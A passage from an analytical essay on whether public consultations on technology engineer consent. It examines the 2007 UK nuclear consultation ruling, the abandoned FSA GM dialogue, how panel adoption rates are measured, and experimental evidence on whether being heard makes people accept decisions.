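3. Another agency chose a group of stakeholders that included environmental groups, the nuclear industry, trade unions, energy companies, public bodies and an academic. They received early drafts, met three days later to discuss them, and had four more days to send written comments. Opinion Leader told them what it would do in response.
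4. Those who had attended received revised drafts and had five days to comment. This time the ministry handled the comments. Its officials decided how to respond and proposed changes to the text.
5. Opinion Leader approved the ministry's changes in meetings or by telephone, without having seen all the comments.
6. Participants received a final version that the stakeholders had never seen.

The ministry, as the client, gained control when it took over the second round of comments. An environmental group could still object that a sentence was misleading, but an official in the department that had proposed the policy decided whether to change it. Opinion Leader never read these objections, so it could not overrule the official on them.

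The standards board accepted that the ministry had the most technical knowledge and could reasonably review technical comments. But the contractor couldn't know whether all the comments were technical. An engineer can correct a figure for a reactor's output, but technical knowledge doesn't settle whether a handout gives too much space to one side, and the ministry had an interest in the answer.

### What the standards board found

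The board published its ruling in October 2008, after the government had made its decision. It found that Opinion Leader had broken rule B14 of the code, which requires researchers to take reasonable steps to ensure that respondents "are not led towards a particular answer".

Opinion Leader had not checked the handouts thoroughly enough. It could rely on stakeholders to catch errors in subjects they knew well, but not to check everything, especially as they never saw the final drafts. When a handout attributed a statement to an easily accessible source, the company should have checked the source or asked someone independent of the ministry to do so. The board thought this was especially necessary because the client had already stated a view that the research was meant to test.

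The company also had no record of who had asked for each of the many changes, when or why. Someone can remove a qualification from a draft one week and add a reassuring example the next, and each change may look harmless. The board said that without an "audit trail" the company could not assess the combined effect of the changes. A final review of everything participants would see might have caught the problem, but Opinion Leader did not do one.

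The board judged that this was "not a minor or trivial breach". It formally notified the company and required it to correct its procedures. The board also found several examples of inaccurate, misleading or unbalanced information, which created "a material risk" of leading respondents. The background section of the ruling misdates Sullivan's judgment to September 2006, five months too early.

*Official ruling* (2008), Greenpeace's announcement, wrongly reported that the trade body had found the consultation "fixed". The board ruled on the contractor's conduct, not the ministry's. It did not find that anyone had meant to mislead participants or that the materials had changed any votes, and it rejected Greenpeace's four other complaints.

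It also didn't list its examples, so the ruling doesn't show which of Greenpeace's objections it accepted. Greenpeace (2007) had submitted a 33-page complaint, and some of its many objections are weak. Greenpeace complained that the handouts used green for both nuclear and renewable energy and blue for fossil fuels, but this would matter little to anyone who read the labels. It also thought the voting questions were loaded because they presented the benefits as statements and asked how "concerned" or "satisfied" people were about the risks. But a question about concern also gives people an easy way to say that they are very worried.

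Other objections are more serious. One handout said that nuclear power could make a significant contribution to long-term targets for cutting carbon dioxide. Greenpeace pointed out that the government's own Sustainable Development Commission had estimated that replacing the existing reactors' capacity would cut emissions by only about 4% of the country's 1990 level. The handout's claim may be defensible, since people differ on what is significant, but participants who knew the figure could have judged for themselves. The handouts also said that a decision "needs to be taken this year". This was the government's opinion, and Greenpeace said that many experts disputed it. A participant in Newcastle said that the video played "doom ridden music" behind the alternative viewpoints and calm music behind the government's. Greenpeace asked to see the video and was refused.

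Nobody can say how much any of this affected the 44%. The organisers ran nine events on the same day, so they could have reasonably estimated the briefing's effect by giving four of the events a version that the environmental groups had approved and comparing the votes.

### The contractor and the ministry reply

Opinion Leader rejected the ruling. According to Daily Research News, its chief executive, Viki Cooke, said that the Market Research Society was not competent to assess "these new forms of deliberative engagement" and that the project had been "sound and fair". Bain (2008), in *Agency chief talks regulation (or lack of it) for deliberative methods*, adds that the company had not renewed its link with the society, because it thought the code did not suit the range of its work. The company supported a separate effort by consumer and participation groups to write guidelines for deliberative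 methods.

Cooke had a point, because the board acknowledged that the society had no guidelines on preparing materials for this kind of research. But the board had faulted the company for keeping no log, not looking up sources and approving changes without reading all the comments, which would be failings in any research project.

The government stood by its nuclear policy. According to Research Live's *UK government stands by nuclear policy after MRS code breach*, the energy department said the ruling concerned a single day of events within a "massive consultation", and that Opinion Leader had won the work in a thorough tender. Greenpeace replied that this argument works only "if you think the public is a small part of a public consultation".

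The department was probably right that its decision did not depend on one Saturday's consultation. If so, it could not consistently cite that consultation as important evidence of public support, but Greenpeace complained that ministers had strongly emphasised the voting figures. The slides had told participants that the organisers would use the scores during the session, and had not mentioned a press release. A spokesman also argued that the lack of guidelines was a reason not to worry about the outcome. That lack may excuse the contractor, but the handout was still misleading.

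### A GM dialogue that never met the public

The government's next attempt to discuss GM food seemed better protected. After the Cabinet Office published *Food Matters*, a report on food policy, ministers asked the Food Standards Agency, the food safety regulator, to explore what consumers thought of GM. The agency announced an independent steering group in September 2009, according to FoodNavigator's *UK to explore consumer views on GM food* (2009). John Curtice, a professor of politics, chaired the group, with Brian Wynne as vice-chairman. Its 12 members also included Jack Stilgoe and Helen Wallace, director of GeneWatch UK, an organisation critical of GM. The budget was £450,000 for a contractor to run the dialogue and £50,000 for an evaluation.

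Wallace resigned on 26 May 2010 and published her letter, which appears in GMWatch's *FSA set to waste half a million plus on PR exercise* (2010). She called the dialogue "nothing more than a PR exercise on behalf of the GM industry". Her evidence included emails released under freedom of information law. On 1 October 2009 the Agricultural Biotechnology Council, the industry group, had offered the agency suggestions for the steering group. It had also written that GM "must be presented as an option within the wider context of food security".

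The agency's background papers for the steering group similarly recommended discussing GM in the context of the world's food supply, and warned that shortages of non-GM soya could force retailers to reconsider their GM-free policies within a year. Wallace disputed the shortage. She also objected that the agency treated GM's role in feeding the world as "context", which gave participants no chance to question it.

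The similarity does not prove that the industry shaped the dialogue, since the papers attributed the recommendation to the government. The council does not seem to have controlled the appointments either, because it is unlikely to have suggested Wallace. The emails are better evidence about the agency's earlier report on GM and animal feed, from August 2009. According to an *Observer* article reprinted by Common Dreams (2010), an official sent the council a draft in November 2008. The agency rejected some of the council's proposed changes but accepted others, including a sentence about retailers' fears of losing their non-GM supplies.

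The agency replied that it had met other interested groups before drafting the report and had asked for the council's comments to avoid leaving it out. Wallace answered that the meetings had been open, whereas the industry's changes had not. It is ordinary practice to ask an industry to comment on a report about its own market, but the retailers' fears then reappeared in the background papers for a public dialogue. A briefing that no lobbyist was writing may therefore have been about to include a lobby group's wording.

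### Wynne's different complaint

Wynne resigned five days after Wallace. His letter, in GMWatch's *New GM dialogue resignation welcomed* (2010), says the last straw was a meeting on 27 May at which Lord Rooker, the agency's chairman, called the public "anti-science" and said the dialogue was about GM. Wynne had joined on the understanding that the dialogue would not be a "GM or not" exercise.

Wynne also had two practical complaints. In November 2009 the steering group had asked for a statement of the government's relevant policies, so that participants could see what their views might affect. The statement arrived just before the group interviewed contractors in May 2010, and it covered food policy but left out farming and research. Wynne had also asked for officials to attend the dialogue and answer the public's questions. The agency instead offered a group of officials who would circulate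 the findings afterwards. He wrote that, in that case, the exercise extracted people's opinions and should not be called a dialogue.

Wallace accused the agency of staging because she thought it had set up the process to improve the industry's reputation. In his letter, Wynne accused it of something closer to tilt. He wrote that the agency held a pro-GM position without recognising it, and that he did not mean the process was intentionally dishonest, which fits his wider theory of how institutions frame questions. He was less careful on the radio. Thompson and Millstone report in *The Limits of Sound Science* that he called the consultation "rigged" to soften up public opinion. Wallace and Wynne both exempted Curtice from their criticism, and Wallace acknowledged that the group had made some changes in response to her concerns.

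They also wanted different briefings. Wallace told Just Food that the industry wanted to frame the discussion around claims about feeding the world, and she objected to that. Wynne wanted the discussion to start with global food security, as the Royal Society had recommended in 2009, and the biotechnology council did too, in its own way. A briefing on food security could begin by asking how to feed more people and compare several methods, or it could begin by presenting GM as part of the answer. Both could have the same title, so a steering group that agrees only on the topic leaves the choice between them to whoever writes the text.

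Fruitnet reported that the agency insisted it was "neither pro- nor anti-GM" and that the dialogue had no predetermined outcome. The remaining members reaffirmed their commitment to a balanced discussion. Hunt (2010), in *Lobby stifles GM debate*, defended the arrangement for the Food and Drink Federation, the manufacturers' trade body. He said that the government had in effect told the agency to hold the dialogue, that the steering group worked at arm's length and in the open, and that campaigners were afraid of a real debate. That fear is hard to believe of Wallace, who had joined the group and stayed for months, but her departure did leave the public without the discussion she said she wanted.

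A new government had taken office in May and was looking for savings. In September its science minister, David Willetts, announced that the project would not continue "in its current format" and that he would review past dialogues instead, according to FoodNavigator's *UK calls off public dialogue on GM*. He did not say whether the resignations had influenced him. No participant ever read a briefing, so neither the agency's claim of balance nor Wallace's charge of propaganda was tested.

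### Contractors and their other clients

Wallace had also attacked Ipsos MORI, one of the companies shortlisted to run the dialogue. Ipsos MORI stated in its bid that since 2009 its reputation research centre had worked with a multinational agrochemical and seed company to develop ideas linking agribusiness with problems such as climate change and to "position the company as a positive force". It also warned that campaigners might "hijack" the dialogue to keep GM food out of Britain, leaving only the industry, which would "struggle to be credible", to mount a defence.

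The warning about campaigners was partly sensible planning, because they had filled the meetings of GM Nation? and had just wrecked the French nanotechnology debate. The remark about defence is harder to excuse, since a neutral organiser has no reason to worry that one side will argue badly. The company did disclose its client in the bid, so the steering group could decide what to do about it. Most large research companies work for both industry and government, and excluding them all might leave few able to run a national exercise.

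The more general worry is that the contractor depends on the client who pays for the panel. A ministry commissions research year after year, while participants come once and have no say in who gets the next contract. Suppose a contractor makes a profit of £20,000 on a panel and expects the ministry to offer five similar contracts. If a quarrel over the briefing cut its chance of winning each from one in two to one in four, it would lose an average of £25,000 in future profit, more than it earns from the panel. The contractor therefore has a financial reason to accept officials' changes, even if nobody at the ministry asks for a favourable briefing.

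A contractor also has a reason to be impartial, because sponsors hire outside companies partly so that people will believe the result, and a company known for convenient findings would be of little use to them. But concern for its reputation restrains a company only if outsiders can see how it behaved. In the nuclear case, the drafting process came to light only after a detailed complaint and a year's wait. Cooke said that most independent evaluators of deliberative projects looked for lessons to improve future practice, which gives a contractor less to fear than an inspection would.

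The evidence that this incentive has changed any briefing is circumstantial. Opinion Leader ran many citizens' juries for public bodies. Daily Research News' *Nuclear Bust-Up for MRS and Opinion Leader* (2008) reports that Deborah Mattinson, who ran the company, also advised Gordon Brown, prime minister at the time of the events. The company let its client settle the stakeholders' last objections. It may have done so to please the client or because it was short of time, since the deadlines of three, four and five days suggest that everyone was in a hurry. Separating the two explanations would require comparing briefings that the same contractors wrote for sponsors with different preferences, or for regular and one-off clients. Neither the nuclear events nor the GM dialogue allows that comparison.

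### Persuasion without a false statement

If Opinion Leader had checked every source, the handouts would have been accurate, but they could still have favoured the ministry. A sponsor that decides which studies to commission can win approval with true results alone. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed how in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). Their example is a prosecutor who chooses what to investigate to persuade a judge to convict, and the same calculation applies to a sponsor and a panel.

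Suppose that a technology is acceptable with probability 0.3, and the panel approves it only if the evidence raises that probability to at least 0.5. The sponsor wants approval whether or not the technology is acceptable, and chooses one test whose result the panel will see. The panel always refuses if there is no test, and approves 30% of the time if the test is perfect.

The sponsor can do better with a lenient test that passes every acceptable technology and 3/7 of the unacceptable ones. A 90-day feeding study might be lenient in this way, since it would pass all harmless foods and also those whose harm takes years to appear. Out of 100 technologies, the results would be:

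| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 30 acceptable technologies | 30 | 0 |
| 70 unacceptable technologies | 30 | 40 |

Sixty technologies pass, and half of those are acceptable. A panel truthfully told that a technology passed therefore puts the probability that it is acceptable at 30/60, or 0.5, and approves it. The sponsor gets approval 60% of the time, twice as often as with a perfect test.

The fraction 3/7 comes from the panel's threshold. If the test passes a share *q* of unacceptable technologies, a technology that passes has a probability of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*) of being acceptable. This is at least 0.5 only if 0.7*q* is at most 0.3, so *q* can be at most 3/7. No other test could raise the approval rate above 60% either, because the panel needs at least one acceptable technology for every unacceptable one it approves, and only 30 in 100 are acceptable.

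The panel in this example knows exactly how lenient the test is and draws the right conclusion from the result. Yet the test doesn't help the panel if wrongly approving a technology is as bad as wrongly refusing one, because it replaces 30 refusals of acceptable technologies with 30 approvals of unacceptable ones.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The sponsor and the panel both start from 0.3, and the sponsor does not know the truth when it chooses the test.
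- The sponsor can choose a test with any error rates it likes, and the panel knows those rates.
- The sponsor reports the result even if the technology fails.
- The panel updates its beliefs correctly, approves at exactly 0.5 and has no other information.

Real panels depart from these assumptions in ways that can help or hurt the sponsor. If participants mistake the lenient test for a strict one, the sponsor can pass far more than 60%. If they suspect the sponsor of hiding failures, they should give less weight to a pass, so even a sponsor that cares only about approval has a reason to let outsiders watch. Panel members who agree on what a technology does may also disagree about whether that is tolerable, so "acceptable" is not a simple fact like guilt. The model shows that selective inquiry can be enough to persuade careful people, but not that any ministry has tried it.

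A second source of evidence can reduce the sponsor's influence. Suppose an independent body runs its own test, which passes every acceptable technology and half of the unacceptable ones. Suppose also that this test's errors are unrelated to those of the sponsor's test. Of the 30 unacceptable technologies that passed the sponsor's test, 15 fail the independent one. The panel approves only the 45 technologies that pass both tests, two-thirds of which are acceptable.

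But a sponsor that knows about the independent test in advance can loosen its own test. If the sponsor's test passes 60 of the 70 unacceptable technologies, the independent test stops half of those 60, and the panel is back to approving 60 in 100. A stricter independent test that passed only 10 of the 70 would prevent this, because the panel would never approve more than 40 in 100, whatever test the sponsor chose.

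The panel must also get the independent result directly. The stakeholders in the nuclear consultation could have been a second source, since some of them knew the subject and opposed the policy. But their last comments went to the ministry, and the participants never saw them.

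## Which recommendations are reported and adopted

When a panel finishes, the sponsor decides what to do with its recommendations and tells the public what it has done. The simplest figure to report is the adoption rate, the share of recommendations the sponsor accepted. A sponsor can achieve a high rate by adopting only what it had already planned, so a high rate does not prove that the panel had influence, even if it appears to.

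### Fifteen out of twenty

Suppose city officials circulate a draft policy on delivery drones, and the council then asks a panel of residents how to regulate them. The panel makes 20 recommendations, 11 of which were already in the draft, including compulsory insurance and a ban on flying over schools. The council adopts those 11 and four of the nine new ones. It announces an adoption rate of 75%, but the rate for the new recommendations is 44%.

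The four adopted recommendations were a night curfew, a public map of flights, a noise limit and a telephone line for complaints, but the panel may not have caused all of them. A residents' association had collected 6,000 signatures for the curfew, and the national aviation authority was about to require the map. That leaves two of the 20 recommendations, the noise limit and the complaints line, that the council probably would not have adopted without the panel.

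A panel's influence is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without the panel (the counterfactual problem). For example, Britain's refusal of two GM crops in 2004 matched the mood of the GM Nation? public debate but followed the results of the farm trials.

The problem can also hide influence. A delivery company might have been about to talk the council out of its ban on flying over schools, and the panel's support might have saved the ban, but a count of new ideas would miss that. A higher adoption rate also doesn't necessarily mean more influence. If a second panel had only five of its 20 recommendations adopted, but all five were adopted because of the panel, it changed more than the drone panel did with 15.

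*Assessing the influence of participation on decision making* presents a method for judging whether the authorities would have made each decision without the participatory process, using evidence from the steps that led to it. Applied to Berlin's citizens' assembly on climate, the method showed that only a small share of the proposals had influenced policy. Those few proposals fit the theory that panels can encourage policymakers, enrich existing policies and break deadlocks.

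### Policy before and after a Brussels panel

The political scientists Julien Vrydagh and Didier Caluwaerts developed a method that relies mainly on published documents:

1. Split the panel's report into separate ideas.
2. Find out what the decision makers wanted before the panel met, from party manifestos, coalition agreements and press interviews.
3. Compare each idea with those plans. It may repeat a plan, add to one, propose something new or demand a radical change of course. Decision makers may also drop a plan because the panel disregarded it.
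4. Compare each idea with the policy that followed, and record whether the decision makers adopted it fully, partly or not at all. A match in intention counts as well as a match in wording.
5. Combine the two comparisons to see whether the decision makers favoured ideas they already held.

Vrydagh (2022), in *Measuring the impact of consultative citizen participation*, applied the method to a panel on transport in Brussels and added a sixth step, interviews with people who had handled the recommendations. In late 2017 the regional parliament brought together 40 randomly selected residents for four days and asked how they wanted to live and travel by 2030. Their answers fed into a ten-year mobility plan that the region's transport administration was already drafting. Vrydagh split their resolution into 74 ideas and compared them with the government's coalition agreement, the manifesto of the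 transport minister's party and the first version of the plan, from April 2019:

| The panel's idea | Fully adopted | Partly adopted | Not adopted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated or added to existing plans | 25 | 10 | 9 | 44 |
| Was new | 7 | 6 | 17 | 30 |

None of the 74 ideas called for a radical change of course. The government fully adopted 57% of the ideas that fitted its plans and 23% of the new ones.

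The table also shows how much the adoption rate depends on what counts as adoption. For example, the panel wanted the police to pay more attention to road safety, and the plan offered only a bicycle police unit. The government adopted 65% of the ideas if partial matches like this count, and 43% if they don't. A sponsor reporting on its own performance can report the larger figure without saying anything false.

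Comparing documents can also make a panel look more influential than it was. The number of full matches between the panel's ideas and the plan rose from 32 to 41 in the final version, from March 2020. But Vrydagh's interviewees said the panel had hardly affected that stage, when negotiators were dealing with technical details. The final plan had a longer section explaining the motives behind it, so it contained more text for the panel's ideas to match.

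The seven ideas were new compared with the politicians' published plans, but the officials interviewed had probably come across them before. These officials were transport experts, and none could remember learning anything new from the panel. Officials rarely publish their own plans, so comparing a panel's ideas with published plans will tend to overstate how much the panel contributed.

Yet the same people said the panel had mattered a great deal. Several parties were reluctant to support the plan, which would reduce the role of cars, and the press had given drivers' objections a lot of coverage. One official called the resolution a godsend and said "we could not have written it better". A member of the minister's staff said the minister could use it to tell other parties that they had misjudged the public. According to Vrydagh, the government would probably not have dared to propose such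 a plan if the panel had defended the status quo. The panel also left a lasting institution, because the parliament later set up permanent committees in which randomly selected citizens sit with elected members.

If this account is right, the panel's influence came largely from ideas the government already held, and counting only new ideas would miss it. Vrydagh (2023) goes further in *Unravelling a Mystery*, a later summary of his research, and argues that a panel can expect to bring about a large change in policy only if its recommendations fit what decision makers want. A match with the sponsor's plans may therefore mean either that the sponsor used the panel for show or that the panel helped get a stalled policy adopted.

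However, the claim about the reluctant parties rests mostly on interviews with people who wanted the plan. Five of the seven interviews were with officials, consultants, the minister's staff and a panel organiser, and the other two with a parliamentary official and an elected member who had helped start the panel. Even the member of the minister's staff said the panel had only contributed to a wider shift in opinion.

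The transport administration had presented the main directions of its plan to the panel, so some of the 44 matching ideas may have come from that briefing. Comparing documents from before and after also cannot show whether residents agreed with the officials independently or repeated what the officials had told them, which matters for judging whether consent was engineered.

### What Spanish councils carried out

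One panel cannot show which kinds of recommendation usually succeed. In *Cherry-picking participation* (2017), Font, Smith and colleagues followed proposals from 39 participatory processes that 25 municipalities in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid had run between 2007 and 2011. They chose the processes by stratified random sampling, to avoid studying only well-known successes, and took at most 20 proposals from each. In 2014 they used official records, press reports and 162 interviews to establish what had happened to each proposal. They counted a proposal as implemented only if the council had acted on it, not if it had only promised to.

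Of the 555 proposals with reliable information, councils had carried out 36% in full and about 32% in part or with changes, and had rejected or abandoned another 32%. Three of the 39 processes led to no full implementation, while in four, councils fully implemented every proposal in the sample.

The researchers then estimated how each of 12 factors affected a proposal's chances when the others were held constant. Six made a clear difference:

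| Factor | Chance of full implementation | Chance in the opposite case |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians and civil servants both fully supported the proposal | 46% | 17% |
| It challenged existing policy or practice | 26% | 42% |
| It was expensive | 24% | 49% |
| Outside funding was available | 49% | 31% |
| The process had a facilitator, outside consultants and good information | 45% | 24% |
| It came from participatory budgeting | 51% | 30% |

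A town's size, wealth and experience of participation made no clear difference to whether its council carried out a proposal, and neither did the number of proposals or the involvement of other authorities. Councils mostly carried out cheap proposals and those they already liked. Font and colleagues conclude that many of the successful proposals would probably have gone ahead even if the public had not asked for them.

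The result for participatory budgeting, in which residents help decide how to spend a sum of public money, suggests a way to avoid this problem. The council commits the money before it consults the public but leaves the choice of projects open. In other processes, a council can wait to see the proposals before deciding whether it can afford any of them. Residents in participatory budgeting also often monitor what happens afterwards.

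The figures probably make councils look somewhat better than they were. Badly run processes leave few records, so the sample is likely to include too few of them, and many of the informants worked for the councils. The researchers also asked about internal support years later. An official whose council built a footpath may remember having supported it all along, which would make support look like a stronger predictor than it was. Most of the proposals were small local projects. If councils preferred ideas that fitted existing practice even for these, a ministry defending a nuclear policy may well be more selective.

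### The OECD's two in three

Sponsors can also cite an international figure from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that keeps a database of panels whose members are chosen by lot. The database now holds 733 cases from 34 countries between 1979 and 2023, according to the OECD's *Innovative citizen participation*. *What are the hard conversations happening around the world?*, a summary of the updated research, reports that authorities accepted at least half of the recommendations in around two-thirds of cases.

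The OECD's figure is consistent with a wide range of overall adoption rates. If every panel made the same number of recommendations, and authorities accepted exactly half in two-thirds of cases and none in the rest, the overall rate would be 33%. If they instead accepted everything in two-thirds of cases and just under half in the rest, it would be almost 83%.

The figure also measures acceptance, so it can include proposals that authorities accepted but never acted on, which the Spanish study would have counted as failures. It does not show how many of the accepted recommendations were already policy, and it counts a new bus stop sign the same as a new law. Perhaps few of the cases concern technology. The OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* classes 41% of the 148 cases recorded from 2021 to 2023 as environmental and 70% as local or regional.

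### Why British dialogues changed so little

Adoption rates are especially uninformative when participants' main concern is hard to turn into a recommendation. Melanie Smallman, who studies science policy at University College London, looked for such concerns in about ten years of British public dialogues on new technologies. Her paper *Science to the rescue or contingent progress?* (2018) compares their reports with those by scientific experts and policymakers on similar subjects.

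The public broadly favoured the new technologies, but participants saw the risks and the social and ethical problems as unpredictable and inherent in the technology. Smallman calls this view "contingent progress". Experts and policymakers instead believed that science solves problems and that more research can measure and manage any risks, a view she calls "science to the rescue". The policy documents resembled the experts' reports much more than the public's.

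To explain why the public's view did not carry over, Smallman interviewed national policymakers for a second article, *Nothing to do with the science* (2020). She argues that policymaking is built around the idea that science solves problems, and treats social and ethical questions as separate. Officials can process a public concern only after recasting it in those terms, and a concern that does not fit is left out. This can happen without bad faith, even when officials sympathise with the public.

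The 2010 dialogue on synthetic biology is a likely example of institutions reinterpreting what participants said. According to Marris, they took participants' questions about the purpose of the research as a request for tighter regulation. A funder could adopt that version in full and report an adoption rate of 100%. *Mini-publics and policy impact analysis*, which examines a citizens' assembly on social care, proposes checking for this by following each recommendation through the policy process and recording whether the authorities accepted, rejected, ignored or reconceptualised it.

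Some of the difference Smallman finds between policy papers and dialogue reports may come from the kind of document, since a policy paper has to propose something a department can do, whereas a dialogue report can leave a worry unresolved. A dialogue report can also influence a particular decision in a policy paper even if the two differ in outlook. Smallman's interviews make the explanation more convincing because they cover how officials handle public views, not only how they write.

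### An American panel with no decision to inform

The British dialogues usually had a ministry or research funder behind them that could use the results. But the 2008 National Citizens' Technology Forum, the American exercise on human enhancement, had no formal way to influence decisions, although a 2003 law had called for public input into nanotechnology research, through citizen panels among other means. *Beyond Engagement Exercises* (Powell, Delborne and Colin, 2011) describes what happened to the forum's results.

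At the six sites, 74 people completed two weekends of meetings and a series of two-hour online sessions, and each received $500. Each site wrote its own recommendations, which the national organisers compiled into one report. The organisers presented the citizens' reports to policymakers, researchers and journalists in Washington later that year. They had told participants that they hoped to give decision makers informed public opinion, but they also wanted to learn whether ordinary people could deliberate well. As far as Powell and colleagues knew, nobody on the national team assessed whether the reports had affected policy.

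The organisers' side defends the forum by arguing that learning and foresight are worthwhile results. Participants discussed the subject intensively at several sites at once, learned a good deal and changed some of their opinions. On this view, the forum also produced knowledge about possible futures while the technologies were still taking shape, when a panel may not yet have a decision to influence.

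The participants in Madison, Wisconsin, were less sure. Delborne and a colleague interviewed all 14, though one recording was lost. Of the other 13, one expected the report to have an impact, five did not, and seven were uncertain or merely hopeful. Nearly all described the forum as a research project. One said the moderators were taking notes on the participants more than listening to their questions, and another jokingly asked whether it was like Stanley Milgram's electric-shock experiment.

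They were especially critical of the online sessions. In two of these, participants from all six sites made more than 40 comments about the environment, health and safety, including questions about how factory workers might be exposed to nanoparticles. The moderators repeatedly ruled such questions off topic. A Native American participant in Tempe, Arizona, asked how her people could refuse nanotechnology in their hospitals and protect the land where they grew medicines. She eventually wrote that she gave up trying to explain.

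Because the subject was human enhancement, the moderators did not want the sessions to turn to products such as stain-resistant trousers. But participants objected that the effects of existing products were the best available guide to future ones, and that the briefing materials had barely mentioned health and environmental risks. One Madison participant learned about the safety concerns through independent reading and became more cautious, but had only the last session left in which to use what they had learned.

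These exchanges point to another weakness of adoption rates. If moderators set a concern aside before the panel writes its report, the concern never becomes a recommendation, so the sponsor never has to reject it. The most effective way to exclude a concern may therefore leave the adoption rate unchanged, or even raise it.

The Madison interviews may not represent the whole forum. The interviewers had also facilitated the local meetings, which participants praised, while the national team ran the online sessions they criticised. The Madison group was better educated and more positive about the technologies than the groups elsewhere. But in a survey covering all the sites, participants also had less faith in the forum's political effect afterwards than before.

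The defence based on learning is partly right. Eight of the 13 participants said they would take part in such an exercise again and the other five said they might. Five of the 13 also said the experience had made them feel more capable as citizens. But almost any well-run forum teaches its participants something, so a sponsor that measures success by learning can count the forum as a success whatever it does with the recommendations. Foresight is also of little practical use if it reaches only the people who attended. The defence would be stronger if the organisers had presented the forum purely as research and education, but they had also said they hoped to inform decision makers.

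### Rejection with reasons

A sponsor may have good grounds for rejecting a recommendation. The Brussels panel wanted drivers from outside the region to pay a toll and residents to pay nothing. A member of the minister's staff said that European law would not allow this. Officials added that residents also made many short car journeys, so exempting them would conflict with the panel's wish for less traffic. The plan moved towards a charge per kilometre for everyone. This was a reasoned rejection because the government gave grounds that others could check and kept the panel's purpose while refusing the measure.

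Selective use means adopting the recommendations that support what the sponsor already wants and finding reasons against the others afterwards. The same member of the minister's staff described how this works in negotiations. When people already oppose a proposal, "we try to find juridical, technical arguments" until the proposal looks like a huge mountain to climb. The arguments may all be true, so checking each one separately will not always reveal selective use.

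A better check is whether the sponsor applies the same standard to the recommendations it adopts. Suppose the council in the drone example rejects a £40,000 noise monitor as too expensive but adopts a £60,000 landing pad that was already in its draft policy. Cost can't be the whole explanation. The council might still have a good one, for instance that fees would cover the pad's cost, which it should state.

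The Spanish figures allow a similar check across hundreds of proposals. Among equally expensive proposals, councils were less likely to carry out those that challenged existing practice, so cost alone does not explain the rejections. This points to selective use, although such proposals may also have faced legal or practical obstacles that the researchers did not measure.

Participants do not usually expect to get everything they ask for. *What the public say* (Burall and Shahrokh, 2010), written for Involve, an organisation that promotes participation, reviewed evaluations of British public dialogues. It found that participants wanted the government to take the final decision on complex technical matters, but also to tell them how it had used their views. The drone council could do this in one page by listing the 11 recommendations it had already planned to follow, the four it added after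 hearing from the panel, and the five it refused, with a reason for each refusal.

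## Whether being consulted makes people accept a decision

A council that rejects most of a panel's advice may still benefit if being consulted makes residents more willing to accept the decision. The charge of engineered consent depends on this effect, since without it a sponsor that stages a consultation is wasting its money. Critics tend to assume that consultation has this effect even when the sponsor ignores the answers, while sceptics expect people to be angrier at a pointless consultation than at none. Psychologists have tested both predictions since the 1970s, mostly on people with a personal stake in the outcome. More recently, political scientists have tested them on people who only read about a citizen panel.

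### A say that changes nothing

Some of the best evidence that people value a hearing for its own sake comes from American courts. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) describes how New Jersey tried to clear a backlog in the 1980s by sending small car-accident claims to an informal arbitration hearing, whose result either side could refuse. Private settlements fell from 92% of cases to 45%, because people who would once have settled chose a hearing instead. Their most common reason was to "tell my side of the story", which both plaintiffs and defendants rated as more important than winning.

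In federal courts in nine states, litigants were more likely to accept an arbitrator's award if they thought the procedure was fair, and their decision depended more on this than on the size of the award (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.20). Accepting was a real choice, since they could have gone to trial instead. But the arbitrator had listened to them before deciding, so this is not evidence that a hearing the arbitrator ignored would have made them as likely to accept.

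In a laboratory experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), an experimenter set students a target for a task. Some students gave their views before the target was fixed, some only afterwards, and the rest had no say. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke. This is the critics' strongest laboratory result. MacCoun sees a danger in such findings, because if people value voice and respect for their own sake, an authority can exploit them by offering these instead of a better outcome.

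The benefit of consulting people after a decision seems to depend on how confident their leader is. *When Does Voice Have to be More Than Only Listening?* reports two experiments in which people who spoke after the decision felt more negative emotion and were more inclined to withdraw than people who spoke before it, but only when their leader was highly confident. A minister who consults on a policy he has already championed probably looks more like the confident leader.

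Other experiments found that giving people a say without influence can be worse than giving them no say. In the 1970s the psychologist Robert Folger and his colleagues identified a "frustration effect", in which people who spoke up and got a poor outcome resented it more than people who stayed silent. The effect appeared when they learned that a peer also thought the outcome unfair. *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) describes a later experiment by the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse, in which one person divided $20 with a respondent and always kept $17. Respondents who were allowed to say something before the division thought the divider less fair, and were less satisfied, than those who said nothing.

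The two sets of results are compatible. The experimenter who set the students' target gained nothing from a high target, whereas every dollar the respondents lost went to the man who had listened to them. Raised hopes may also matter. Hildreth, Moore and Blader found in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (2014) that having a say makes people expect to get what they want, which leaves them more disappointed when they don't. By this reasoning, a company that asks the public about its own product runs a greater risk of backlash than a regulator with no money at stake.

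Giving employees a chance to state their views may help less when they think their manager disregards what they say. At a Dutch healthcare organisation, 137 employees rated how much chance they had to give their views, how far their manager disregarded those views, how often they spoke up and how much conflict their team had. Employees with more chance to give their views spoke up more, and those who spoke up more reported less conflict. But the first of these links weakened as disregard rose. Once employees rated disregard above about 2.5 on a seven-point scale, the benefit for team conflict was too small to detect, though the survey did not show that it turned into harm. Employees were surveyed only once, so bad relations in a team may have caused the low opinion of the manager.

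Fourteen managers answered the same questions and, on average, admitted to slightly more disregard than employees reported (2.5 against 2.1). With so few managers, this is only weak evidence that some empty consultation goes unnoticed.

### People who only read about a panel

Few people sit on citizen panels, so a sponsor that wants public acceptance has to win over people who only hear about the panel. Two survey experiments, in Ireland and in Flanders, Belgium, tested how such people react when a government follows a panel's advice and when it does not.

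In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) asked 1,309 Irish adults whether the country should introduce a basic income of €200 a week. They then described an imaginary decision that went against each respondent's view. For a third of respondents, no citizens' assembly took part. For another third, an assembly had recommended what the respondent wanted, but the final decision overrode that recommendation. For the rest, the assembly had recommended the opposite, and the decision followed its advice. The researchers also varied whether parliament or a referendum made the decision.

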